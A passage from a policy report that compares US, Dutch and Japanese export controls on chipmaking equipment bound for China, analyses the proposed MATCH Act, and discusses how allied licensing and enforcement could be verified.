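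The United States has since used trade agreements to seek a more explicit bargain. According to Rogowsky, Malaysia and Cambodia agreed in October 2025 to align with all American unilateral export controls in force, and to ensure that their companies did not undermine the controls or supply restricted goods in place of American firms. Neither country makes advanced lithography machines, so they give up much less by agreeing to this than the Netherlands would.

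### Where allied rules still fall short of American ones

The main differences in public rules are as follows. They do not show how often officials refuse a licence, which matters just as much.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide sales of advanced machines | Licence for any buyer in China; presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies | Licence for any buyer outside the EU; case by case | Licence for any foreign buyer; reportedly no presumption of denial |
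| Named companies and factories | Entity List, plus controls on any factory making advanced chips | Only through EU sanctions | Only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Components | Controls on parts for listed machines and for Chinese toolmakers | Controls on specially designed parts for listed machines; none aimed at Chinese toolmakers | No controls aimed at Chinese toolmakers |
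| Servicing and citizens' work | Licence to help advanced Chinese factories, even with uncontrolled goods | Controls on listed parts, software and know-how; not on engineers' work as such | Service controls only for weapons of mass destruction |

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, predicted most of these gaps in Senate testimony in February 2023, before either ally had published its rules. Later changes have narrowed the gap in machines much more than the other three. Because of the gap in components, a Chinese company trying to build its own etching machine may be able to buy ordinary Dutch or Japanese parts for it, but cannot buy American ones without a licence.

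Servicing is the most disputed gap. Dutch and Japanese companies were still maintaining machines in advanced Chinese factories in 2026, while American toolmakers could not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In 2024 there were reports that the Dutch government would not renew some of ASML's licences to service and supply parts in China, but servicing continued. The reports may have concerned particular machines or customers, or the government may have changed its mind.

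### Why the allies aligned

The timing suggests that American policy was decisive for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch and Japanese usually acted within a year of an American step.

| American step | Dutch step | Japanese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chipmaking | In force September 2023 | In force July 2023 |
| October 2023: older immersion scanners | In force September 2024 | – |
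| December 2024: more equipment and factories | Announced January 2025, in force that April | Announced January 2025 |

This sequence cannot show whether Washington persuaded its allies or pressured them. There is good evidence that the Dutch were at least partly persuaded. In 2019 American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on what China could do with ASML's technology, and the Dutch then held back EUV machines. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would raise the chance of a NATO member one day facing advanced weapons built with it. The ministry had no obvious reason to exaggerate in an internal document. But the memo also cites an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so even here persuasion and pressure are hard to separate.

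Other European governments have sometimes introduced controls before the United States. Spain added quantum computing technologies to its national control list in May 2023, sixteen months before BIS adopted its worldwide rule. This is some evidence of a shared security concern, although Spain had far less trade to lose in quantum computers than the Netherlands had in scanners.

US pressure on allies is also well documented. Members of Congress wrote to Tokyo, and the December 2024 rule showed that BIS would override a partner that did not follow. But pressure has not reliably produced matching rules. South Korea did not yield in the following months. The MATCH Act, a pending US bill, would extend US controls to allies that do not match them. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that his country "will not be dictated to" by the bill, according to *Trade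 minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

The exemptions cannot explain the 2023 rules, because BIS had not yet created the 2024 licence exception or written the December rule. They explain the later measures better. Japan was added to the American table of exemptions in the same month it tightened its own list, and the Dutch regained licensing decisions on older immersion scanners by controlling their export themselves. Keeping control of licensing may have been enough to persuade a government already inclined to restrict a machine.

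Commercial interests mostly discouraged alignment. Dutch and Japanese companies could have sold more to China while American companies were absent. They also feared that if they left, foreign competitors would take their place and use the revenue to catch up, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*. A joint agreement reduced that risk because it would also bind the most likely competitors, but the companies would still lose sales.

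Commercial interest is more useful for explaining why the allies went no further. The Dutch ministry said in 2023 that its rule covered only a small part of the affected companies' products. According to ChinaTalk, servicing can bring in up to 25% of a toolmaker's income. Both governments have left most servicing unrestricted. Most likely, security concerns and American diplomacy led the Dutch and Japanese to control advanced machines, the exemptions made later steps easier, and their companies' interests kept the controls narrow.

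## The US bill to extend controls to allies that do not match them

Congress may soon act to close the remaining gaps in allied controls. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give the governments of toolmaking countries a few months to match American restrictions on China. The Commerce Department would then have to impose those restrictions on exports from any country that had not matched them. The bill keeps the equivalence condition that section 9905 sets for the Security Fund but replaces the payment with a penalty. Because the fund is empty, a government that fails the condition now forfeits no money, whereas under the MATCH Act it would lose the final say over its own companies' exports.

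The bill had not become law by 9 December 2026. It was part of the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027, which both chambers of Congress still had to vote on.

### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. He offered a milder substitute in the House Foreign Affairs Committee later that month, and in June he filed a third version as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July lawmakers were moving to add it to the defence bill along with two bills on AI chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

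The released defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had relayed a warning from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, that negotiators might leave the act out because it was too broad. That report appeared on the morning of 8 December, before Congress's printers produced the bill's full text at 5:30 that afternoon.

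The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. One risk is that party leaders tie the bill to a dispute over temporary government funding.

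### How the text changed between April and June

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) was much harsher than later versions. Its opening statement named 15 Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC, and toolmakers such as NAURA and SMEE. It also covered any factory that had ever belonged to a Chinese toolmaker or to one of five chip companies, and the factories of firms that had a joint venture or research agreement with any of them. This would have covered much of China's chip industry and possibly some foreign companies' plants.

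In the committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), Baumgartner removed the names and the clause on partners. The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), made smaller changes.

| | Introduced, 2 April | Committee substitute, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
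| List of equipment and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 240 |
| Possible delay | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Policy on servicing | Denial | Licence required | Licence required |
| Chip companies whose factories all count | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
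| Confidential certification to Congress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed |

The two later texts identify SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through a 2022 law on government purchases of Chinese chips. Each company's factories all count, including those that make only older chips, if US end-user or end-use controls covered the company on 1 January 2026. Huawei's and Hua Hong's factories count only if they make advanced chips.

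The longer deadline matters to allies that have to change their laws. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the deadline under the original text would have been 31 May, or 29 August with the delay. Under the June text, the deadline would normally be 29 August, and 28 October at the latest.

Baumgartner also added protection for American toolmakers. Commerce may not use the delay in a way that harms their technological lead over allied competitors. Another clause clarifies that Congress is not directing officials to tighten American controls alone while allied controls remain weaker in practice.

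### The June text as a timeline

#### Day 0: talks begin

As soon as the bill became law, BIS and the State Department would have to ask each "allied supplier country" to adopt two sets of controls. The first would cover "key chokepoint" equipment throughout China. Allies would require a licence to supply it to any buyer there, with a presumption of denial, and a licence to service it. The second would cover important Chinese chip factories and toolmakers. Allies would presume denial for almost anything made with American technology that was going to one of these sites, and would require licences for servicing there.

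#### Day 90: the lists

Officials would then identify the equipment and the factories. A machine counts as a chokepoint if neither China nor any other country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to American and allied products. The list of chokepoints must include certain entries already on the American control list. One of those entries covers immersion scanners, and Baumgartner left out one of that entry's technical limits, apparently the one based on overlay. The original bill explicitly covered every immersion scanner "regardless of overlay".

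Officials must also consider components, such as deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. If they leave out one of the suggested components, they must explain the omission to Congress. Germany could therefore become an allied supplier country because of Zeiss's optics, even though no German company makes an immersion scanner.

#### Day 120: the progress report

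The agencies would tell Congress which allies had not adopted each set of controls and what the United States could do about it. They would also have to assess "any additional incentives needed to encourage adoption". This requirement is the closest the MATCH Act comes to the Security Fund, because it would let officials recommend paying allies, but the June text provides no money for it.

#### Day 240: certification or penalty

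The agencies must now either certify that all allied supplier countries have adopted both sets of controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. Commerce must then extend American controls to exports from the listed countries. It can claim jurisdiction over their machines, withdraw exemptions such as those of December 2024, or restrict the use of American components. The bill sets no separate date for these rules. BIS would also write to the chief executives of the affected toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties, which would make it hard for them to claim later that they did not know the rules.

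The servicing clause is oddly broad. It directs Commerce to require a licence for all servicing at the important Chinese factories unless every ally has matched the US controls, even if the company doing the servicing is from an ally that has. If Japan missed the deadline and the Netherlands met it, ASML's engineers might still need American licences. Officials could later lift the requirement for the Netherlands, but they would not have to.

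#### The one possible delay

Commerce can postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days. To do so, it must certify that the delay serves national security and that at least one ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. It must also tell Congress how it is preventing Chinese companies from stockpiling equipment in the meantime, as they did in 2023.

Another date in the June text appears to be a mistake. Officials must certify by day 180 that every relevant export already requires an American or allied licence with a presumption of denial, but allies have until day 240 to adopt that policy. In the original bill, the allies' deadline came a month before day 180. Baumgartner seems to have moved that deadline and forgotten to change the certification date.

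### What an ally would have to match

#### "Same practical effect"

Under the MATCH Act, an ally can copy the American approach or adopt "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". This standard is clearer than section 9905's undefined "substantively equivalent", and it depends mainly on results. The Netherlands could keep its officially country-neutral rules and case-by-case review if its officials refused the same sales as BIS. It would not meet the standard if it copied the American list word for word but approved most applications.

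American officials would still have to find out which applications the Dutch refuse, and the June text provides no method for doing so. A presumption of denial allows some approvals, and the text leaves it entirely to American officials to decide how many Dutch approvals are too many.

#### American content above zero

The MATCH Act's definition replaces the usual 25% de minimis threshold with zero, so it would cover a $60 million scanner containing just one controlled $600 sensor.

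A toolmaker could not easily escape the controls by replacing its American suppliers, because the definition also covers machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American software, technology or equipment. Like the foreign direct product rule, it therefore covers nearly every modern chipmaking machine.

#### Servicing

Besides repairs, servicing includes installation, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote. A video call in which an ASML engineer in Veldhoven helps a Chinese factory adjust a scanner would count. The June text requires a licence for servicing but drops the original's policy of denial, so officials could approve a safety repair and refuse an upgrade.

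Restricting servicing would be the biggest change for the Netherlands and Japan, which have left most servicing in China unrestricted. It would also affect Chinese factories sooner than a ban on sales, because they depend on parts and engineers for the machines they already have.

#### Existing foreign-owned plants

The new controls would exempt existing plants in China that belong to companies headquartered elsewhere, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing. A plant would lose this exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company, and new foreign-owned plants would not get it. It's unclear whether a new building at an existing site would count as part of the old plant.

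#### How controls end and return

If an ally adopts matching controls after the deadline, the agencies "may" lift or change the American controls on exports from that country. They must first give Congress their evidence and explain how they will monitor the ally's policy. If they later find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, including through its licensing practices, they "shall" reimpose American controls within 60 days. The provision expires after five years.

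This fills a gap in section 9905, which does not require a partner to be checked again after it joins. But it would penalize an ally that relaxed its policy without guaranteeing relief to one that complied late.

### What the December text changes

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators softened the MATCH Act before they put it in the defence bill. He said it would still require a ban on the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that companies may currently sell to China. McGuire has long argued for countrywide controls, so he would be quick to notice a concession.

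"Several" tools could mean a shorter list than the June text's broad test would produce. A short list would be easier for allies to match and would leave American officials less room to add machines later. The pressure over servicing seems to have survived, since Techkoll cites a South China Morning Post report that the defence bill presses allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip factories. It was unclear from the first reports whether the negotiators had kept the 240-day deadline, the 60-day delay or the rules for ending controls.

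### One Dutch scanner under the June text

Suppose that in early 2027 a Chinese-owned factory that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars orders an NXT:1980i, one of ASML's older immersion scanners. Under current rules, Dutch officials would decide whether ASML could sell it.

The president signs the bill on 1 January. American diplomats ask the Dutch government to presume denial for all immersion scanners going to Chinese-owned factories and to require licences to service those already there. On 1 April BIS and the State Department list the NXT:1980i as chokepoint equipment. A month later they tell Congress that the Netherlands has not adopted the controls. ASML can still ship the scanner if it gets a Dutch licence and finishes the machine in time, so the customer has a strong incentive to press for early delivery.

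By 29 August the Dutch government has to choose:

- If it adopts the controls, a Dutch official presumably refuses the licence. BIS leaves Dutch exports alone, and the Netherlands keeps its own licensing system.
- If it refuses, BIS claims jurisdiction over the scanner. ASML then needs an American licence as well as a Dutch one, and BIS presumes denial.
- If it has begun changing its rules but needs more time, Commerce can postpone the choice until 28 October.

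ASML would probably lose the sale whether the Dutch matched the US controls or Washington extended its own. By matching, the Dutch would keep the power to decide, but they could use it only to reach much the same decisions as Washington, and they would have to defend those decisions to Beijing. A Dutch minister who expected Chinese retaliation might even prefer to let BIS act so that the Dutch could blame the Americans.

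BIS can enforce its decision from within the United States. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for ASML's DUV scanners in San Diego, so Commerce could forbid their use in machines for China. Commerce could also apply an existing US ban on servicing goods exported in breach of US rules. ASML engineers who repaired such a scanner would then risk penalties themselves.

ASML could still sell an NXT:1980i to Samsung's existing factory in Xi'an if Dutch officials approved. BIS would block more sales to a SMIC factory than to the carmakers' supplier, including sales of simpler machines, such as dry scanners, that are not chokepoint equipment.

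### The case for a penalty

The sponsors want to close the gap that allied sales and servicing leave in American controls. Baumgartner told Reuters that the MATCH Act would prevent sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American toolmakers have given up sales and service contracts there since 2022, but Chinese factories can still buy some comparable machines from Japan and the Netherlands and have them maintained. When they do, the United States loses revenue with little effect on China.

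The allies' record partly supports the bill's sponsors. The Netherlands tightened its controls on machines in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Japan did so in 2023 and 2024 and announced further controls in 2025. Both usually followed Washington, but they have done much less to restrict servicing, components and sales to named companies. Existing incentives haven't closed those gaps. South Korea did not adopt matching controls even when BIS offered an exemption in return.

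A common deadline could also reassure allies about one another. The Dutch government has less reason to fear that Nikon will replace ASML in China if BIS restricts Nikon when Tokyo does not. Japan would probably fail the June test today because it reportedly applies no presumption of denial and restricts servicing only when it is connected to weapons of mass destruction. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could all be affected, according to IO+.

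### Objections and replies

#### Who decides on Dutch exports

The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies sell to China. In November it told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The lower house of parliament then asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (ANP, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would also write to Congress (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a visit to the Gulf to spend two days lobbying in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

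The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other. He and the Dutch object more to Washington making the decision for them than to restricting China. The Netherlands has controlled exports of immersion scanners since 2023, so it can reasonably claim to have shown good faith already.

The June text begins with months of consultation and lets allies use their own legal methods, which is a real concession, particularly to the Dutch, who prefer not to name China in their rules. But the consultation means less because the American government sets the deadline, judges the result and imposes the penalty. It does not offer to change its own policy if the allies persuade it that a machine is harmless.

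#### Whether American law can reach a Dutch machine

States generally regulate what happens on their territory and what their own citizens and companies do. ASML is a Dutch company that ships scanners from the Netherlands, so the US bases its claim to jurisdiction on the American technology in the scanners or used to produce them. Many international lawyers doubt that a state keeps jurisdiction over technology after it crosses a border.

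A Dutch court considered a similar claim in 1982, after the Reagan administration had barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, cited the ban as its reason for not delivering seismic instruments. The District Court of The Hague found that the United States had no adequate basis in international law for the ban and ordered Sensor to deliver. The administration withdrew the controls that November after European protests.

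The American answer is that nobody has to use American technology, and that companies that use it accept its conditions. The foreign direct product rule is a precedent. This argument is fairly strong when a company knowingly buys a controlled American component, but weaker when a machine is covered only because a chip inside it was etched with an American tool years earlier, because the machine's maker had no realistic alternative.

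Winning the argument might not help ASML much, because an American court would apply a clear act of Congress even if it conflicted with international law, and ASML has American staff, factories, suppliers and customers. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions, and it could add the MATCH Act to the list. ASML would then have to break either European or American law. Under rules adopted in 2021, China's commerce ministry can also order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified.

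#### Lost sales and faster Chinese development

The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In October, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said he hoped American politicians would see after the midterm elections that the bill was a bad idea, Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reported. Opponents also argue that more restrictions may fail to stop China, because Chinese factories that cannot buy foreign machines have to buy Chinese ones and help improve them.

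Supporters can point out that the June text covers only tools that China does not make in high volume at a comparable standard, so Chinese factories could not easily switch to domestic suppliers. It would also bar Chinese toolmakers from receiving American and allied components, which could slow their development. But the comparability test gives Chinese companies a strong incentive to make comparable tools, and it gives Beijing a clear list of what to fund. Even if the restrictions work for several years, ASML could still end up with a Chinese competitor.

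#### Supply of ordinary chips

Chow reported that Beijing has denounced the plan to include the MATCH Act and the two AI chip bills in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. The objection has some force, although China has an obvious interest in making it. Immersion scanners also print ordinary chips for cars and industrial machines, and countrywide controls would apply to the scanners whatever the factory made. If a Chinese plant could not get spare parts, carmakers outside China might lose chip supplies.

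The exclusion for existing foreign-owned plants and the option to approve servicing licences for ordinary factories both reduce this risk. Limiting the controls to factories that make advanced chips would reduce it further, but would make them easier to evade.

#### Diplomacy without an automatic penalty

The STRIDE Act, a separate American proposal, would try to align allies' controls mainly through diplomacy. The January 2023 understanding is the strongest evidence for that approach, because it brought Dutch and Japanese controls into force within months. Both governments enforced the rules through their own officials, who know the companies and can inspect shipments. BIS would find it much harder to police ASML and Tokyo Electron without those officials' help, and a government that resented the MATCH Act might help less.

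Diplomacy has been slower on the matters that cost allies most, and another request for servicing controls could fail as earlier ones appear to have done. The MATCH Act would give American negotiators a threat that they need not carry out if an ally agrees in time, but a public threat also makes it harder for the ally to agree. Jetten and Sjoerdsma have promised to do "everything in their power" to get the bill scrapped, so they would find it awkward to adopt its terms voluntarily a few months later. Gallego's position, with tighter controls but a narrower bill, might have made that easier.

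## Checking whether controls match and subsidies are disclosed

American officials must decide whether an ally's controls match their own before they can apply the Security Fund's equivalence condition or the MATCH Act's penalty. The fund would also need a way to check whether partners disclose their chip subsidies, one of the commitments that section 9905 asks the State Department to promote. Congress did not prescribe a method for either check. Lawyers and engineers can compare published rules fairly quickly, but learning how a partner applies its rules is much harder, because governments keep most licence decisions secret and China controls access to the factories where the exported machines end up.

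### Five parts of equivalence

Officials could measure at least five parts of a country's export restrictions separately.

| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Items listed | How many of the machines on the American list the partner also lists |
| Buyers covered | How much of Chinese demand for those machines needs a licence |
| Licensing policy | Whether officials start from a presumption of denial |
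| Actual decisions | What officials approve and refuse, and on what conditions |
| Enforcement | Whether machines stay with the buyer and the use that officials approved |

Comparing two countries' published rules reveals a lot about the items, something about the buyers and the policy, and almost nothing about decisions or enforcement. The MATCH Act's test of "same practical effect" depends mostly on decisions and enforcement.

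### One list, two results

Suppose that Chinese factories order 100 machines of the same type from each of two countries, A and B, whose control lists describe the machine in identical words. Of each 100, 60 are for factories that make advanced chips and 40 are for factories that make ordinary ones.

Country A requires a licence for every buyer. Its officials presume denial for advanced factories and approve only 6 of the 60 orders from them. They approve 20 of the 40 ordinary orders, but one of those buyers passes its machine on to an advanced factory.

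Country B requires a licence only for sales to factories it has named. New companies it has not yet named place 20 of the 60 advanced orders, and their machines ship without a licence. Officials review the other 40 orders case by case and approve half. The 40 ordinary machines also ship without a licence, and because nobody checks on them, buyers pass 4 to advanced factories.

| Machines reaching advanced factories | Country A | Country B |
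|---|---|---|
| Shipped without a licence | 0 | 20 |
| Shipped with a licence | 6 | 20 |
| Passed on by ordinary factories | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 44 |

Country B lets through more than six times as many machines as Country A, although their lists are the same.

Approval rates would be a poor guide to this difference. If companies apply for every order that needs a licence, Country A approves 26 of 100 applications and Country B approves 20 of 40. But companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. If Country A's toolmakers submit only 30 applications and officials approve the same 26, its approval rate is 87%, against 50% in Country B, so the stricter country looks more lenient. To correct for this, officials would need to know which orders companies turned away, which only the companies know.

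Counting licences also overestimates trade when the licensed goods are not shipped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that there had been "very few shipments" of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China compared with the number of licences BIS had authorised, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). He did not disclose either number.

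### What governments publish about their controls

Control lists are the easiest part to check, because governments publish them to tell companies what needs a licence, and engineers can compare the technical limits in them. Companies sometimes confirm which machines a change affects. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) named the two scanner models the new Dutch rule covered, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

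The evidence on buyer restrictions is less clear. CSIS found in March 2025 that no ally had put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies, "at least not publicly". Later that year, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that the Netherlands and Japan had restricted sales of some ASML and Tokyo Electron tools to particular buyers. Both could be right if the restrictions exist only in licence decisions or private instructions to companies. An unpublished list of buyers protects an ally from Chinese retaliation but also makes it hard for the ally to prove that it has matched American policy.

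The American rules on which buyers are restricted also keep changing. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Less than two months later it suspended the rule because of trade negotiations with China and moved the effective date to 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). An ally that had copied the rule promptly would have been stricter than the United States for a year.

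The United States makes its licensing policy public, with BIS writing its presumption of denial into its regulations, but other countries do not necessarily do the same. The conditions attached to licences are harder to follow, even within the US government. A condition might forbid a factory to use a machine to make advanced chips, so an approval with that condition allows much less than one without it. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had removed conditions from licences without consulting the other departments that review applications. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions. Allied governments, which are outside that review process, are even less likely to learn of such changes.

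#### The missing Dutch figures

The Netherlands has reported on its strategic exports every year for more than 25 years. *Dutch Export Policy on Strategic Goods in 2023* (2025) includes an annex on the licences the government refused for military goods. But since September 2023, when its licence requirement for immersion scanners took effect, the government has left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports.

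Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (2025) revealed that the Dutch government leaves most of ASML's sales to China out of its figures for dual-use exports. The foreign ministry said it must disclose licences for goods on the EU's list, such as EUV scanners, but not for goods that only the Dutch had listed. It added that readers could easily trace figures for the latter to specific companies and so learn commercially sensitive information. The ministry had told parliament that China bought €253 million of Dutch dual-use goods in 2023, which made it the sixth-largest destination. Reuters calculated that China would have come first if the ministry had included ASML's controlled sales. ASML publishes its total sales to China, more than $7 billion in 2024, but does not break them down by type of machine.

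The ministry's concern is genuine, because it expected only about 20 applications a year and ASML is the only Dutch company that makes these scanners, so even a count of refusals would reveal something about ASML's business. But that does not justify publishing nothing, since the ministry could release the figures after two years or give a range. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX objected that disclosure exists to give an accurate picture of states' military capabilities, and that more secrecy is "in nobody's interest".

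Secrecy has also limited what the Dutch parliament can find out. The government revoked one of ASML's licences around the end of 2023, and a member of parliament asked whether it had done so at Washington's request. The government did not answer that question, Sterling reported for Reuters.

### What customs and sales figures add

China's customs service publishes import figures, so outsiders can partly check an ally's exports without that ally's help. These figures showed the stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect in 2023. Average prices can also suggest what kind of machine was imported. If Chinese customs recorded ten Dutch scanners at an average of $60 million each, they would probably be immersion machines, because older types cost much less.

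Customs data do not identify the buyer's factory in enough detail. In these records, a scanner for Samsung's plant in Xi'an looks much like one for a Chinese chipmaker, although American policy treats the two very differently.

Toolmakers' own records are far better evidence. The House Select Committee asked the five largest toolmakers for sales data, and all five cooperated, including ASML and Tokyo Electron. The committee found that five Chinese chip companies under American restrictions were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each toolmaker. Companies under restrictions by 2025 had provided 45% of the combined Chinese revenue of four of the toolmakers since 2022. State-owned companies provided 69% of all five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

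The 45% figure includes sales to companies that Washington restricted only after they had bought the machines, so it overstates toolmakers' sales to buyers already under restrictions. The committee relied on the companies' figures without auditing them, and it did not examine whether any sale broke the law. Still, within 11 months, a legislature with no power over Dutch or Japanese licensing learned more about who buys the machines than either government publishes.

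The June text of the MATCH Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would require officials to give companies and the public a regular, confidential way to submit this kind of evidence. Lam Research could, for example, report that it had lost an order to Tokyo Electron after BIS refused it a licence. Officials would need to confirm such reports because American toolmakers would benefit from making allies look lax.

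### The platform for exchanging licensing data

Governments can also share unpublished information with each other. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau runs a platform for this, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, describes as secure. The State Department's Office of Inspector General reported in 2024 that a select group of chip technology suppliers used it to exchange "select unclassified, nonproprietary export licensing data". The members' names do not appear to be public.

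Such an exchange can stop a Chinese buyer who is refused in one country from buying in another. If Dutch officials refuse a machine for a particular factory and tell Tokyo, Japanese officials will recognise the factory when it tries to buy a similar machine from Nikon. EU governments already have a similar duty. Before they approve a sale of dual-use goods, they must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that state.

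The platform is less useful for proving that controls are equivalent. "Nonproprietary" presumably rules out prices, technical details and much else in companies' applications. "Select" means that someone chooses what to share, so a government that approved too many sales could report its refusals and omit its approvals. Washington would need every decision on a listed machine, or at least a random sample it picked itself. A complete list for Dutch immersion scanners for one year would fit on a page.

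The platform probably costs little, because the bureau's ITSI money also had to pay for export control training in several regions. Trust is a greater obstacle than cost, because allies would be sharing details of their companies' sales with the government of those companies' main competitors.

### Checks inside Chinese factories

BIS checks in two ways whether foreign buyers comply with its rules, according to the Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). In a pre-licence check, officials look into the buyer before they approve a sale. In a post-shipment verification, they visit afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be.

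BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to an amendment to the defence bill published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Its officers carried out just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, or about 127 each if there were also 11 officers that year. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, roughly 32 for every check. This ratio overstates the problem because many applications are for low-risk buyers and officers can concentrate on the suspicious ones.

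Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted 30 officers abroad. BIS's budget request for fiscal 2027 would go further, raising the number from 25 to more than 65 and adding 290 agents, at a cost of $151.9 million, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. BIS may have added posts since 2025, or the two counts may use different definitions. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* puts the whole request at $450 million, up from $235 million the year before.

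#### What Beijing allows

More officers would help only if China gave them access. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, BIS asks China's commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and Chinese officials accompany the American officer. The ministry can therefore delay a check, and the factory knows when to expect one. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that, for some exports, the ministry must also vouch for the buyer in an end-user statement before BIS will consider the application. That statement is weak evidence if the suspected diversion would serve Chinese government policy.

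In October 2022, BIS put pressure on the ministry by announcing that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List. Chinese companies then had a strong reason to ask their government to allow checks, and the ministry allowed more of them. This threat works less well on companies such as SMIC, which are already on the Entity List.

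Chinese law also limits what inspectors could learn remotely. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A factory that wanted to send its production records to the US government to show that it had followed the export controls might first need the Chinese government's permission.

#### Finding a scanner and knowing what it prints

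A scanner is much easier to find than a small component. Specialists need weeks to install it, so its owner can't easily move it for a few hours. An inspector could therefore confirm quite reliably that an NXT:1980i was still in the factory named on its licence.

It is hard to find out what a factory makes with a scanner, because the same scanner can print chips for cars one week and advanced chips the next. An inspector would need to see masks, production records or finished wafers, which every chipmaker treats as trade secrets. The House Select Committee calls tools with this range of uses "node-agnostic" and warns that Chinese factories may use them to make more advanced chips than American regulators have assessed.

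ASML's engineers probably know more about how customers use its machines than any visiting official, because they work on them regularly. A strict servicing control would make Chinese factories less productive, but it would also remove the foreigners best placed to notice a diverted machine. The House committee instead recommends using technology to track equipment and requiring toolmakers to sell only to the final user. Tracking could show that a scanner had moved, but not which chips it was being used to make.

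American officers have no automatic right to check a scanner that only the Dutch have licensed. The United States would have to rely on Dutch checks, which would also require China's consent.

Published penalties partly indicate how seriously a government enforces its rules. In January 2026 Exyte, a German engineering company, agreed to pay BIS $1.5 million over the transfer of more than 800 items within China to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The items were ordinary and needed a licence only because of the buyer. Dutch officials might never bring such a case, because the Netherlands has no equivalent of the US Entity List. Few penalties can therefore mean that companies comply, that officials do not investigate, or that the conduct is legal.

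### Certifications that only Congress would see

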